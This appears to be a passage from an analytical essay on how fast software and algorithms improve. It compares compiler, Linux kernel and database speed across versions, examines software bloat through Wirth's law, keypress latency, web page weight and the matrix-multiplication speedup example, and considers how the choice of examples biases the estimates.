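Suppose a city wants a camera on at least one end of every street, using as few cameras as possible. A simple method picks any street with no camera at either end, puts one at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. The streets it picks share no junctions, so any plan needs a separate camera for each of them, and this method uses at most twice the minimum. Before October, the strongest limit proved assuming only P ≠ NP was a factor of about 1.41, so a polynomial-time method with a factor between 1.41 and 2 was still possible. The new proof shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed factor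 below 2 unless P = NP.

This means some approximation algorithms stopped improving because they were already as good as possible. The proof applies to worst-case guarantees, so programs can still do better on real street maps. It also doesn't rule out a better guarantee for the travelling salesman problem.

### Do the gains remain concentrated?

The memory and approximation results strengthen the finding that a minority of problems gets most of the gains. In each survey, about four fifths of the problems or more showed no measurable improvement. The results for parallel methods weaken the finding somewhat, since more than half of the problems have a parallel method, but the number of processors limits the speedups.

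Counting approximation also adds problems to the minority with extreme gains. Approximation improves most on problems where every exact method is exponential, which scored zero in the 2021 survey. Between a quarter and a third of them have polynomial-time approximations. Liu's counts suggest there are 22 to 26 of these exponential problems, so approximation would add six to nine to the 16 or so with extreme gains in exact running time. The share of problems with extreme gains would rise from 14 percent to about a fifth.

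Approximation explains little of the slowdown in exact algorithms after the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggested that it might have drawn researchers away from exact algorithms, or that slower progress on them might have pushed researchers towards approximation. But approximation algorithms have improved for about 8 to 12 percent of the problems in each decade since the 1970s. This rate has been too steady to make up for the fall in exact improvements, from a third of the problems per decade to 7 percent.

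The agreement between the four surveys is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Algorithm Wiki lists all four among the publications its database has supported. Thompson co-wrote or supervised every one, and Lynch worked on all but the first. All four use the same list of textbook problems, so any bias in that list affects them all.

The list is poorly suited to assessing approximation because it leaves out tasks that have no exactly right answer, such as generating an image with a given texture. People depend most on approximate methods for these tasks, so the figure of 20 percent probably understates how much approximation has contributed to computing.

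## Compilers, databases and operating systems tested version against version

Most computing time goes to software that nobody cites as a success story, such as operating systems, databases and the code that compilers produce. The surveys of textbook problems don't cover this software, but testers can run old and new versions on the same machine, as Koch and colleagues did with optimization solvers. Most of the resulting rates lie between a 5 percent loss and a 6 percent gain in speed per year.

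### Compilers

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the result run faster, for example by moving a calculation out of a loop if its answer never changes. In 1998 Todd Proebsting proposed a rule of thumb, now known as Proebsting's law, that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years. The blog post *[Research] [Tech] Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reproduces his argument:

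1. Compile some benchmark programs twice, with optimization switched on and off. The ratio of the running times is everything that optimization contributes.
2. Assume that the ratio is about 4 and that people have worked on optimization for about 36 years.
3. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years.

A doubling every 18 years is 3.9 percent a year. Proebsting compared this with about 60 percent a year for hardware and suggested that researchers might do better to work on making programmers more productive. His hardware rate was reasonable at the time. Our World in Data gives a doubling of computing capacity every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, or 59 percent a year, though Sherry and Thompson's SPECInt baseline is 32 percent a year.

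The 4 and the 36 were assumptions, picked to give a period that echoes the 18 months of Moore's law. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, measured the ratio on a 600 MHz workstation. For eight programs that mostly handle whole numbers, optimized code ran on average 3.3 times as fast as unoptimized code (range 2.4 to 5.0). For nine scientific programs, the average was 8.1 (range 3.5 to 17.3). Counting from 1955, Scott estimated yearly gains of 2.8 percent for the first group and 4.9 percent for the second. Without the two scientific programs that sped up about 17-fold, the second group's average is 5.6, or about 4 percent a year over 45 years, which matches Proebsting's guess.

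Some flaws in the test lower the ratio and others could raise it. The manufacturer's C compiler makes some improvements even with optimization switched off, which lowers the ratio. But the manufacturer also supplied the optimized scores and could tune the settings for each program, which could raise it. For the scientific programs, Scott compared those scores with unoptimized code from a different compiler, so part of the 8.1 comes from the difference between the two compilers.

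A larger problem is that Scott used only one generation of compilers. The method spreads the total value of optimization evenly over 45 years, so it can't show whether most of the gain came before 1970 or after 1990. Finding that out requires compiling the same program with an old compiler and a new one.

A later blog post with Scott's title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), reports such a test of LLVM, a widely used compiler system. The tester compiled a library for processing 3D models with version 2.7, from 2010, and version 11, from 2020, and timed twelve of its algorithms. The changes in running time ranged from a 26 percent decrease to a 5 percent increase. The geometric mean is a speedup of about 13 percent in ten and a half years, or 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, speed would take about 60 years to double, though the post suggests 50.

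The newer version of LLVM took 2.2 times as long to compile the library with optimization. LLVM's compiling speed, which matters to developers because they run the compiler all day, fell by about 7 percent a year.

This test took one evening and covered only one library. Programmers had already tuned the library's code by hand, which left the compiler less to improve, so programs written with less care may have gained more. Even so, Scott's long-run average of 3 to 5 percent is probably too high for recent compilers.

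### The Linux kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and other programs have to go through it to read a file or send data. In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) recorded which kernel operations took the most time in five workloads, including a database and a web browser. They then timed these operations on one server under each Linux release from 3.0 (2011) to 4.20 (2018). That range contains 41 releases, the number given in the slides for their talk, although the paper's introduction gives 36.

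Three quarters of the operations were slower in the last release than in the first, and two thirds of those had slowed by at least half. Across the 24 results in the paper's main chart, the average operation (again a geometric mean) took about 40 percent longer, which means it lost roughly 4.5 percent of its speed a year.

All of the slowdown came after version 4.0, released in 2015. Up to then the average operation had become about 12 percent faster, so a study that ended in 2015 would have shown progress. From 4.0 to 4.20, the average operation's time rose by 58 percent. The database tester Mark Callaghan, in Small Datum's *Linux syscall performance regressions explained* (2019), interprets the results the same way and dates the slowdown from version 4.7.

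Even the early progress is doubtful. Kernels before 3.9 did not recognize the test server's lighter power-saving states, so they ran its newer processor at a lower effective speed. The patch that fixed this sped up the tests by 21 percent on average, which is more than the total gain up to version 4.0, so the kernel may not have become any faster on 2011 hardware.

#### Eleven causes

Ren and colleagues traced most of the slowdowns to 11 changes: four security measures, four new features and three configuration problems. The table shows some of the changes that caused the largest slowdowns.

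| Change | Kind | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for the Meltdown flaw | Security | 22% on average, up to 63% |
| Fix for the Spectre flaw | Security | Up to 89% |
| Memory accounting for groups of programs | New feature | Up to 81%, later 9% |
| Debugging feature left on by mistake | Configuration | 50% on average |

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors. To save time, a processor works ahead before checking whether a program may read a piece of memory. With Meltdown, this left traces from which a program could recover the kernel's private data. The fix removes most of the kernel's memory from the map that ordinary programs use, so the processor must switch maps whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel. Switching takes at least 400 to 500 processor cycles, whereas the whole round trip into the kernel used to take under 100. Chip designers had therefore gained some of the lost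 speed unsafely. SPECInt programs spend little time in the kernel, so a hardware baseline built on them hardly reflects the loss.

Some of the slowdown was avoidable. The Spectre fix slowed select, a common operation, by 68 percent. Ren and colleagues cut this to 5.7 percent, with the same protection, by rewriting a few lines of the kernel. Developers took 6.5 years to begin optimizing the memory accounting, which helps to run isolated "containers" on one machine. The debugging feature stayed on in several releases of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and getting it switched off took 11 months.

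How much users notice depends on how much time their programs spend in the kernel. The data store Redis spent 41 percent of its time there, the database PostgreSQL 17 percent, and Spark, a system for large computations, 3 percent. If all kernel work took 40 percent longer, these programs would take about 16, 7 and 1 percent longer. When Ren and colleagues disabled all 11 changes, Redis sped up by an average of 19 percent across the kernels they tested and by 56 percent at most. The web servers Apache and Nginx sped up by 6.5 and 10 percent on average.

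New hardware may not have made up for the slowdown in the kernel's own operations. By Thompson's figures, single-processor performance grew about 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, or about 15 percent between versions 4.0 and 4.20. On a chip that needed the security fixes, a new server with the new kernel would have performed the average operation more slowly than an old server with the old kernel.

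Companies that can afford to tune the kernel avoid part of this. Google has more than 100 engineers doing so for its data centres, and each new version can take them 6 to 18 months. Ren and colleagues tested Ubuntu's default settings on Intel processors, which is closer to what an ordinary user gets.

### Databases

PostgreSQL is a free database with a new major release about once a year. People use it for transactions, which read or change a few records (to record a payment, for example), and for analytical queries, which summarize millions of records (to total a year's sales by region, for example).

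#### Transactions

Vondra (2024), in *Performance Archaeology*, tested PostgreSQL releases spanning about two decades on a 44-core machine built around 2016, with 1 to 256 clients sending requests at once. PostgreSQL often became 20 to 50 times faster with many clients, but it became slightly slower with few.

Much of the gain came from changes to locking. A database uses locks to stop clients from changing the same data at the same time, and in old releases clients spent much of their time waiting for one another. A factor of 20 to 50 over twenty years is 16 to 22 percent a year. But hardly anyone ran PostgreSQL on 44 cores in the mid-2000s, so its developers had little reason to prepare for it, and Vondra calls the comparison "not entirely fair". The figure measures how well the software can use parallel hardware that arrived later, so a small business with a few users gained nothing from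 the improvement.

#### Analytical queries

Vondra's earlier tests of analytical workloads, reported in 2ndQuadrant's *TPC-H performance since PostgreSQL 8.3*, cover releases from 2008 to 2020. He ran the same 22 queries on every version, first limiting each query to one core. Queries became about twice as fast, or 6 percent a year. Loading the data became about 1.5 times as fast, or 3 percent a year. Letting queries use several cores roughly doubled their speed again, though it made little difference on the medium-sized data set.

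The average again hides some losses. Before running a query, PostgreSQL's planner estimates how much work different ways of carrying it out would take and chooses the one that takes the least. In version 9.3, a smarter planner chose a bad plan for one query on the largest data set, and the query became far slower. Vondra concluded that earlier versions had found the good plan by luck. Without this query, the total time for the other 21 on that data set fell from about 2.7 hours to 1.2. Excluding it describes those 21 more fairly, but a user who depended on the excluded query would have been better off not upgrading.

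#### Recent releases

In 2024 Vondra judged that Postgres's analytical performance had been mostly unchanged since version 11, from 2018, and that work on transactions now takes a lot of effort for gains of around 5 percent. Callaghan got largely similar results for later releases. In Small Datum's *Using sysbench to measure how Postgres performance changes over time, November 2025* (2025), he ran 32 small tests on versions 12 to 18, with one client on an 8-core machine and twelve on a 48-core one. In most tests of reading data, performance stayed flat over the six years. The main exception was writing data with twelve clients, where half of the tests improved greatly from version 17 on. In one of them, the processor time per operation fell by about 30 percent.

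Small Datum's *CPU-bound sysbench on a large server* (2026) reports that, with 40 clients, a trial release of Postgres 19 runs one counting query about three times as fast as version 17 because of a better query plan. A few other queries may have lost up to 5 percent of their speed since version 12. Results also depend on the benchmark. Small Datum's *HammerDB tproc-c on a large server, Postgres 14 to 19 beta1* (2026) uses a different transaction test and finds small losses in versions 16, 17 and 18, and usually a small gain in 19.

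MySQL, another widely used free database, has slowed down. According to Small Datum's *Using sysbench to measure how MySQL performance changes over time, November 2025* (2025), versions 8.0 to 9.5 handle about 30 percent fewer simple lookups per second than version 5.6 when few clients are active. Version 5.6 first appeared in 2013 and 9.5 in 2025, so the loss averages about 3 percent a year. Version 5.7 was only about 10 percent slower than 5.6, and most of the loss came with version 8.0 and its later updates. Tests up to version 9.7 in Small Datum's *Sysbench vs MySQL on a small server* (2026) found few further losses, but Callaghan thinks the earlier ones are unlikely to be reversed.

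### The yearly rates compared

The table puts these results next to Sherry and Thompson's hardware baseline. A speedup below 1 is a slowdown.

| Software | Period | Speedup | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers, whole-number programs | 1955–2000 | 3.3 | 2.8% |
| Compilers, scientific programs | 1955–2000 | 8.1 | 4.9% |
| LLVM compiler | 2010–2020 | 1.13 | 1.2% |
| Linux kernel operations | 2011–2018 | 0.71 | −4.5% |
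| PostgreSQL, analytical queries on one core | 2008–2020 | about 2 | 6% |
| PostgreSQL, transactions with many clients | about 20 years | 20–50 | 16–22% |
| MySQL, simple lookups with few clients | 2013–2025 | 0.7 | −3% |
| Hardware (SPECInt) | 1978–2017 | 50,000 | 32% |

None of the software improved as fast as the long-run hardware baseline. Single processors have improved more slowly since the mid-2000s, by roughly 10 to 14 percent a year in Shape of Code's data, and PostgreSQL with many clients improved faster than that. But PostgreSQL was tested on a machine with 44 cores, so a single-processor baseline is too low for the comparison.

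### Where the missing speed went

It is hard to keep the task the same when comparing versions of system software. Linux 3.0 and Linux 4.20 both read files for programs, but only 4.20 protects against Meltdown while doing so. Users who value that protection got some benefit in exchange for the lost speed. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the slowdown was often larger than necessary, since better code could remove most of the delay added by the Spectre fix and the memory accounting.

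Database tests have the same gap. USENIX's *Postgres performance* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists features added in each release, such as copying changes to another server, and notes that some improvements appear only in specific cases or help background work. Vondra adds that performance also became much steadier, which his throughput figures don't measure. An online shop may care more about avoiding occasional long delays than about average performance.

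Running time measures only part of a compiler's value. *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* points out that optimization also shrinks programs, which matters for small devices with little storage, and that high-level languages depend on it to remove the overhead of their convenient features. Programmers can then write simpler code that runs about as fast as before, a benefit that a test of old C++ code can't detect.

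"Yannis' law", from the same 2005 post as Proebsting's argument, estimates how much more productive programmers have become. A small text-indexing program that took a good programmer a week or two to write in 1972 took an hour or two in 2003. That is about a 40-fold gain, or 12.6 percent a year, three times Proebsting's rate for compilers. The figure rests on one exercise and a rough estimate, and part of the gain came from using fast machines wastefully, as the law's author acknowledges. If the estimate is even roughly right, much of the progress in software has saved labour instead of running time.

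The choice of test can also favour one version. Tests can only use tasks that every version can perform, so they leave out new features. Vondra avoided a more modern set of analytical queries partly because old releases lack the features it needs. One of the Linux tests, which reads a single page from a large file, slowed by 54 percent after the kernel began to prepare neighbouring pages in advance. That change helps programs that go on to read those pages.

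### Were these programs chosen for being slow?

Linux, LLVM, PostgreSQL and MySQL are a small sample of programs, as SAT, linear programming and factoring are of problems. A sceptic who cited only Linux and MySQL would make the same mistake as an enthusiast who cites only Grötschel's planning model.

The Linux study is less open to this complaint than most. The researchers chose operations by how much time real workloads spent on them, before they knew which had slowed, and they described the result as a surprise. A second machine, a laptop, showed similar effects for 10 of the 11 changes. But the finding may be prominent partly because it was surprising, since a paper reporting that Linux had stayed about the same would have attracted less attention. The study also ended within a year of the Meltdown and Spectre fixes, so the yearly rate looks worse than it might over a longer period.

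Proebsting wanted to provoke and chose round numbers that made a good joke, but Scott's measurements were close to his estimate.

Vondra works on PostgreSQL and has a reason to show progress. Callaghan looks for slowdowns, and he tests with a single client partly because that exposes them. They still agree that PostgreSQL's performance improved a lot with many clients and little or not at all with few. Callaghan also publishes results that show no slowdown, and he calls PostgreSQL "boring" because of such results.

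The best check on selection is MariaDB, which developers split off from MySQL in 2009. Callaghan tested both with the same benchmark and found that MariaDB had hardly slowed over its releases. Modern MariaDB was 13 to 36 percent faster than modern MySQL, according to the MariaDB Foundation's *How MariaDB and MySQL performance changed over releases*. The foundation paid for the work and had an obvious interest in that comparison. But the result fits Callaghan's later tests of MySQL, and it means the performance of two databases with the same origin and similar uses can change at quite different rates.

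All of these programs are also popular, maintained by people who care about speed, and free to download in old versions. Testers can rarely compare versions of a company's internal software or an online service, because the old ones are gone. If less carefully maintained programs slow down more, even this sample makes software in general look better than it is.

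## Software bloat

Linux and the big open-source databases are a small part of the software that people find slow. Critics of everyday programs complain of software bloat, meaning that programs use more time, memory or storage without a matching gain in what they do. Their strongest claim is that software uses up all the gains in hardware.

### Wirth's law

Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, made this case in a 1995 article, "A Plea for Lean Software". He recalled that a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes around 1970, and wrote that modern editors needed 100 times as much. He thought people accepted this growth because hardware was improving so quickly and because customers could not tell essential features from merely nice ones.

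Wirth's law is the saying that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser, who wrote in a book on the Oberon system that "software manages to outgrow hardware in size and sluggishness". Wirth's counter-example was Oberon itself, an operating system he helped build between 1986 and 1989 to show that a convenient and flexible system could run on a fraction of the usual memory and processing power. Oberon is good evidence that leaner software was possible, but a single system can't show how fast other software was slowing down.

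The law is a claim about two rates. Suppose a program makes the machine do a fraction b more work each year for the same task, while hardware speeds up by a fraction h. Each year, the user's waiting time is multiplied by

(1 + b) ÷ (1 + h)

Wirth's law holds only if b is larger than h. If hardware speeds up by 32 percent a year, Sherry and Thompson's baseline, a program would have to become 16 times slower on the same machine in ten years for the law to hold. If hardware speeds up by 10 to 14 percent a year, as single processors have recently, the program would have to become 2.6 to 3.7 times slower. The Linux kernel's operations took about 40 percent longer after seven years of releases, which is a much slower rate of decline than either case requires. A joking variant called Gates's law, under which software halves in speed every 18 months, implies a 100-fold slowdown per decade.

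Even Wirth's own example fails this test. Editors grew 100-fold in 25 years, or 20 percent a year, while doubling every two years would have given chips about 5,800 times as many components over the same period. The example is about size rather than speed, but it suggests that software used up only part of what hardware gained. That weaker claim is much easier to defend, because it only requires b to be above zero.

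### From keypress to screen

The engineer Dan Luu had a "nagging feeling" that his computers responded more slowly than those of his childhood. He filmed keyboards and screens with a high-speed camera to measure the time from when a key began to move until the character fully appeared. The Mac Observer and PC Gamer's *The latency problem* reported some of his results.

| Computer | Year | Delay |
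|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 60 ms |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 ms |
| SGI Indy | 1993 | 60 ms |
| Custom desktop with a 165 Hz display | 2014 | 50 ms |
| ThinkPad X1 Carbon with Windows | 2016 | 150 ms |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 70 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows 10 | 2017 | 200 ms |

From the Apple IIe to the PowerSpec, the delay grew by an average of 5.7 percent a year, although processors became thousands of times faster. For this pair of machines, Wirth's law is literally true. However, Luu kept only the task constant, showing one character in the computer's default terminal program. The keyboard, display, processor and operating system all changed.

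Some of the extra delay comes from hardware. The Apple IIe takes less than 9 milliseconds to register a key, while a typical modern keyboard takes 18 to 30. Luu found in *Keyboard latency* that keyboards alone can differ by as much as 45 milliseconds. Old picture tubes changed colour almost instantly, whereas a flat panel can need 10 milliseconds.

Luu's custom desktop shows how much of the delay comes from software. Raising its display's refresh rate from 24 to 165 frames a second cut the delay from 140 to 50 milliseconds. Only 18 of the 90 milliseconds saved came from a shorter average wait for the next frame. The other 72 imply that the system was holding about two finished frames in a queue before showing them. Luu measured the PowerSpec's 200 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, the most its built-in graphics could send to his display. If it queued frames in the same way, more than 80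 milliseconds of its delay came from that low refresh rate.

Very little of the delay is computation. Stapelberg (2018) timed each stage on a Linux machine with a keyboard controller he had built. Linux took 0.15 milliseconds to process a keypress and the text editor Emacs took 0.28, while waiting for the display could add as much as 16. A former Apple engineer told Luu that on iPhones the actual work takes a few milliseconds and the rest is waiting as one process hands the event to another. A faster chip or a better algorithm would not shorten the delay much.

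Luu tested whatever devices he came across over a few months, so this is a convenience sample. Not every old machine was quick. Ink & Switch, a research group that reprinted his figures next to its own tests, lists the Symbolics 3620, a 1980s workstation, at 300 milliseconds. But his explanation for the trend fits what happened with SAT. Published benchmarks of terminal programs used to measure only how much text they could display per second, so developers worked on that. After Luu published the programs' delays, some developers looked for ways to reduce them and succeeded. Delay had probably grown partly because nobody was competing on it.

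### Heavier web pages

The weight of a web page is the amount of data a browser downloads to show it. According to HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, the median home page on mobile devices grew from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to about 2.56 megabytes in July 2025, a threefold increase, or 11.7 percent a year. Desktop home pages roughly doubled, growing 7.7 percent a year. Mobile home pages were still growing in the last of those years, by 8.4 percent.

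The method of counting stayed the same over the decade, but the sites and what they offer changed, and the figures don't measure speed. On the median mobile home page, images take up 911 kilobytes and JavaScript code 632, while the HTML, which contains the text, takes up 22. Sharper pictures are an improvement for at least some readers. Code that a page downloads but never runs is a clearer case of bloat, and it comes to 251 kilobytes (after decompression) on the median mobile page.

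Heavier pages take longer to appear, but the time increases proportionally less than the weight. In *Total page weight and the Core Web Vitals*, Karel (2026) compared how long the main content of about 200,000 sites took to appear for real visitors. The median was 1.2 seconds for sites under 1.2 megabytes and 1.8 seconds for sites over 5 megabytes. The heavier sites were thus at least four times the weight, but their median time was 50 percent longer, and some of that difference may be due to other differences between the sites.

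Web pages seem to be getting heavier and somewhat faster at the same time. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) describes recent gains in web performance as "real, but uneven", whereas under Wirth's law pages would load more slowly each year despite faster phones and connections.

### Memory in large Java programs

Nick Mitchell and Gary Sevitsky at IBM studied why large programs in Java, a language common in business software, needed so much memory. Their *Building Memory-efficient Java Applications* (2008) gave programmers a quiz on how much space simple data takes up. An eight-letter word took 64 bytes. The letters took 16, since Java then used two bytes for each, and the other 48 held bookkeeping data such as the word's length and the type of object. A whole number stored as an object took four times the space of a plain one.

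These overheads add up because large programs have many layers, each of which wraps the data again. Mitchell and Sevitsky report that a simple transaction could take a few hundred thousand method calls, in which one piece of code runs another. A server with a gigabyte of memory could sometimes support only a few hundred users, with each using several megabytes.

A program that uses a lot of memory isn't necessarily wasteful, since storing recently used data can save a lot of time. Mitchell and Sevitsky (2007), in *The Causes of Bloat, The Limits of Health*, therefore used data from dozens of applications and benchmarks to help developers separate effective from excessive use of memory. Their approach holds the program and its data constant and measures how much of the memory is used effectively. This is a good way to find waste, but it doesn't give a yearly rate of change, because a program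 whose memory is three quarters overhead today may have been just as wasteful ten years ago.

### Unused code in machine learning software

Zhang and Ali-Eldin ran the best-controlled of these tests in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They examined four machine learning frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for training and running models. They recorded which parts of the code each of ten jobs used and deleted the rest. Then they reran the jobs on the same machine and checked that the results had not changed.

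The deletions shrank the libraries by 40 to 55 percent and the GPU code by 66 to 75 percent. Their effect on running time was much less consistent.

| Job | Original time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying one batch of images (PyTorch) | 8 s | 44.6% |
| Generating text with Llama 2 (vLLM) | 43 s | 12.7% |
| Training an image model (PyTorch) | 179 s | 2.3% |
| Training a translation model (TensorFlow) | 4,779 s | 0.0% |

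The saving of "up to" 44.6 percent in the paper's abstract comes from the shortest job. Most of the time saved was loading time, which averaged 2.6 seconds per job however long the job lasted. This would be noticeable in a service that starts a fresh copy of a program for each request, but not when training a model for an hour.

The savings in memory were larger, but they depended on how the program loaded its GPU code. On a newer GPU, the smaller libraries cut peak main memory by 12 to 18 percent when the program loaded all the code at the start. They cut it by 0.3 percent or less when the program loaded each piece only on demand, because most of the unused code then stayed on the disk anyway.

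Much of the deleted code was there for a reason. At least 80 percent of the deleted GPU pieces were for other models of GPU. One library contained versions for six different designs, which lets the supplier offer everyone the same download, though a user with one GPU needs only one version. Different jobs also used mostly different GPU code, so a library trimmed for one job would often fail on another.

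Excess code causes problems other than longer running times. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured 15 containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Bloat made up as much as 80 percent of a container. It increased setup time by as much as 370 percent and the number of known security flaws by as much as 99 percent.

### From six hours to 0.4 seconds

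Matrix multiplication is the standard example of how far a program can be from the best possible one, which none of these measurements shows. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used it to argue that better software could replace some of the gains that shrinking transistors no longer provide. They made a simple Python program more than 60,000 times faster on the same machine. An earlier version of the example, in Leiserson's *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), reaches a speedup of 53,292 times and divides it into smaller steps.

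The task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications by the ordinary method. The machine has 18 processor cores.

| Change | Time after it | Factor | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 s | | |
| Rewrite in Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 | Less overhead |
| Rewrite in C | 1,156 s | 2.1 | Less overhead |
| Change the order of the loops | 178 s | 6.5 | Better use of memory |
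| Switch on compiler optimization | 55 s | 3.3 | Less overhead |
| Use all 18 cores | 3.0 s | 18.0 | More of the hardware |
| Work in blocks | 1.8 s | 1.7 | Better use of memory |
| Split the matrices repeatedly | 1.3 s | 1.4 | Better use of memory |
| Let the compiler use vector instructions | 0.70 s | 1.9 | More of the hardware |
| Write vector instructions by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8 | More of the hardware |

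The gains from reducing overhead multiply to a factor of about 59. Python interprets each statement every time it runs, whereas a compiler translates the whole C program beforehand. The interpreter's extra work is waste in the ordinary sense because it contributes nothing to the answer.

Using more of the hardware gives another factor of 59. The Python program used one core out of 18 and no vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, so most of the chip was idle. "Bloat" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the problem was unused hardware more than unnecessary work. The last step also includes some other tricks, such as rearranging the data in advance.

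Better use of memory gives a factor of 15, and the steps that achieve it are the ones that could most plausibly be called algorithmic. A processor fetches data from memory in runs of eight neighbouring numbers. With the original loop order, the program reads one of the matrices column by column, but the matrix is stored row by row, so the program uses one number from each run and discards the other seven. Swapping two loops fixes this. Working in blocks also helps, because the program can reuse numbers while they are still in the processor's cache. Computing one row of the answer takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64 by 64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes about half a million.

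Repeated splitting first made the program about 50 times slower, because the splitting continued down to single numbers and the program spent its time on bookkeeping. The program became the fastest version so far only when Leiserson stopped splitting at small blocks and handled those with plain loops.

None of these steps reduces the 137 billion arithmetic operations, so the whole 53,292-fold speedup would count as no improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey. Strassen's method reduces them by saving one multiplication in eight each time it splits the matrices in half. Matrices of this size can be halved 12 times, so the method can save at most a factor of (8/7)¹², or about 5, before counting the extra additions. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) gives 18 additions for a pair of 2 × 2 matrices.

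Gains from better-tuned code are easy to mistake for gains from better algorithms. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports speedups of 8 to 30 times over the numpy library for matrices of whole numbers, but none for matrices of decimal fractions. Strassen's algorithm alone would have to halve the matrices 16 times to give an 8-fold speedup, which would require matrices with about 65,000 rows. The new program probably gets most of its speedup by working on smaller pieces, which largely avoids numpy's poorly tuned code for whole numbers.

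#### How typical is the example?

The matrix multiplication example is not very typical. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls it a problem for which Python is "completely unsuited" and says to expect "very exaggerated results" from it. Leiserson also warned students that they would not generally see improvements of this size. The people who made the example famous were arguing for more work on software performance, so they had a reason to want a big number, as with Grötschel's planning model.

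Also, few serious users would choose this starting point. Intel's ready-made library did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so a single call to it, as with numpy, would have brought nearly the whole speedup. The example still shows where the time goes. It also shows that removing waste can speed up a program only so much. The final program ran at 42 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make the ordinary method at most 2.4 times faster on this machine.

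### Does bloat count against fast algorithms?

Critics of optimistic forecasts, such as Jaron Lanier, sometimes cite slow everyday software as a reason for doubt. But bloat is a gap between the programs people use and the best possible ones, whereas algorithmic progress is a change in the best possible ones. The running time a user experiences is the product of the two:

time in use = best possible time × waste factor

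Suppose the best method for some task becomes 100 times faster over twenty years, while the waste factor rises from 10 to 2,000. The user then waits twice as long and would reasonably say that software has got worse, even though the algorithm has improved by 26 percent a year.

The waste factor can rise because algorithms improve. If a company leaves its program unchanged for ten years while researchers make the best method 50 times faster, the program's waste factor grows 50-fold, although it runs as fast as before. A large gap could therefore mean that the best algorithms improved quickly and programmers were slow to adopt them, or that programmers became careless while algorithms stood still. Telling these apart requires measurements over time, which the Java and machine learning studies were not designed to provide.

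How much waste matters also depends on the algorithm. For the maximum subarray problem on a list of a million numbers, Kadane's method needs a trillion times fewer steps than brute force and a million times fewer than Grenander's. If careless programming made every step of Kadane's method 53,292 times slower, it would still run about 20 million times as fast as perfect brute-force code and 19 times as fast as perfect code for Grenander's. But it would be much slower than well-written code for Shamos's method, which needs only 20 times as many steps as Kadane's. So waste on this scale can completely cancel an ordinary algorithmic gain, but not the extreme gains made on some textbook problems.

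Bloat is thus weak evidence about how fast algorithms improve, but strong evidence against assuming that users automatically receive the improvement. Multiplying a research speedup by a hardware speedup gives the gain for ordinary programs only if the factor they lose to waste stays constant, which it did not in the case of Luu's delays.

Programmers also can't be expected to close the gap at a steady rate. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. The matrix example fits this prediction, since the first few changes cut hours from the running time and the last one cut a third of a second.

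### What people get in exchange

The main defence of slow software is that people want other things from it besides speed. When Leiserson asked his class what matters more than performance to people who build software, the first answers were deadlines and cost. In his slides, he adds correctness, reliability and ease of maintenance, among others, and describes performance as a currency that can buy them. Someone who needs a matrix product once can run the Python program overnight and would be foolish to spend a week on vector instructions, but someone who needs a thousand products an hour has to do that work.

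Luu, whose measurements critics of bloat like to cite, largely accepts this defence. A modern keyboard reads its keys with a general-purpose processor, which can be slower than the Apple IIe's dedicated chip but lets owners reprogram the keys and makes the keyboard cheaper to design. A modern operating system passes each keypress through many steps because it has to run other programs safely at the same time. Luu also doesn't think that simplifying computers is the way to make them respond quickly again. The iPad Pro responds about as quickly as a good machine from the 1980s because Apple added more engineering, including faster refresh rates and careful control of buffering.

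The defence works less well when the bloat burdens someone other than the person who chose it. A site's owner saves work by including a large ready-made script, but visitors pay for the download. At 15 cents per megabyte, a price HTTP Archive uses for a phone without a data plan, the median mobile home page costs 38 cents to open. Buyers also often can't see the effects of bloat in advance, which was Wirth's point about customers. Security is a mixed case, because users needed the fixes that slowed the Linux kernel, but unused packages in machine learning containers brought in security flaws. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)*, written in Wirth's memory, complains of 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of outside code. It treats poor security as the worst result and slowness as a lesser concern.

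If programmers are trading efficiency for other things, they should trade less of it away when hardware becomes expensive. *No Bit Left Behind* (Sartor, Hirzel and McKinley, 2008) reported that the high cost of memory was creating demand for efficient programs, while programmers were moving to languages like Java, which use more memory but make it easier to write reliable code. Wirth's explanation leads to the same prediction, since he blamed bloat partly on how fast hardware improved. But on the trade-off view, leaner programs would cost more to develop or do less, whereas on Wirth's view customers would hardly miss what was gone.

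## How much the choice of examples changes the estimate

In Sherry and Thompson's survey, 30 percent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware at an input size of a million. If someone picked three families at random, the chance that all three did would be 0.30³, or about 3 percent. At a billion, where 43 percent of families improved faster than hardware, the chance is about 8 percent, and at a thousand it is well under 1 percent. Someone who presents three problems whose algorithms all improved faster than hardware therefore probably didn't pick them at random.

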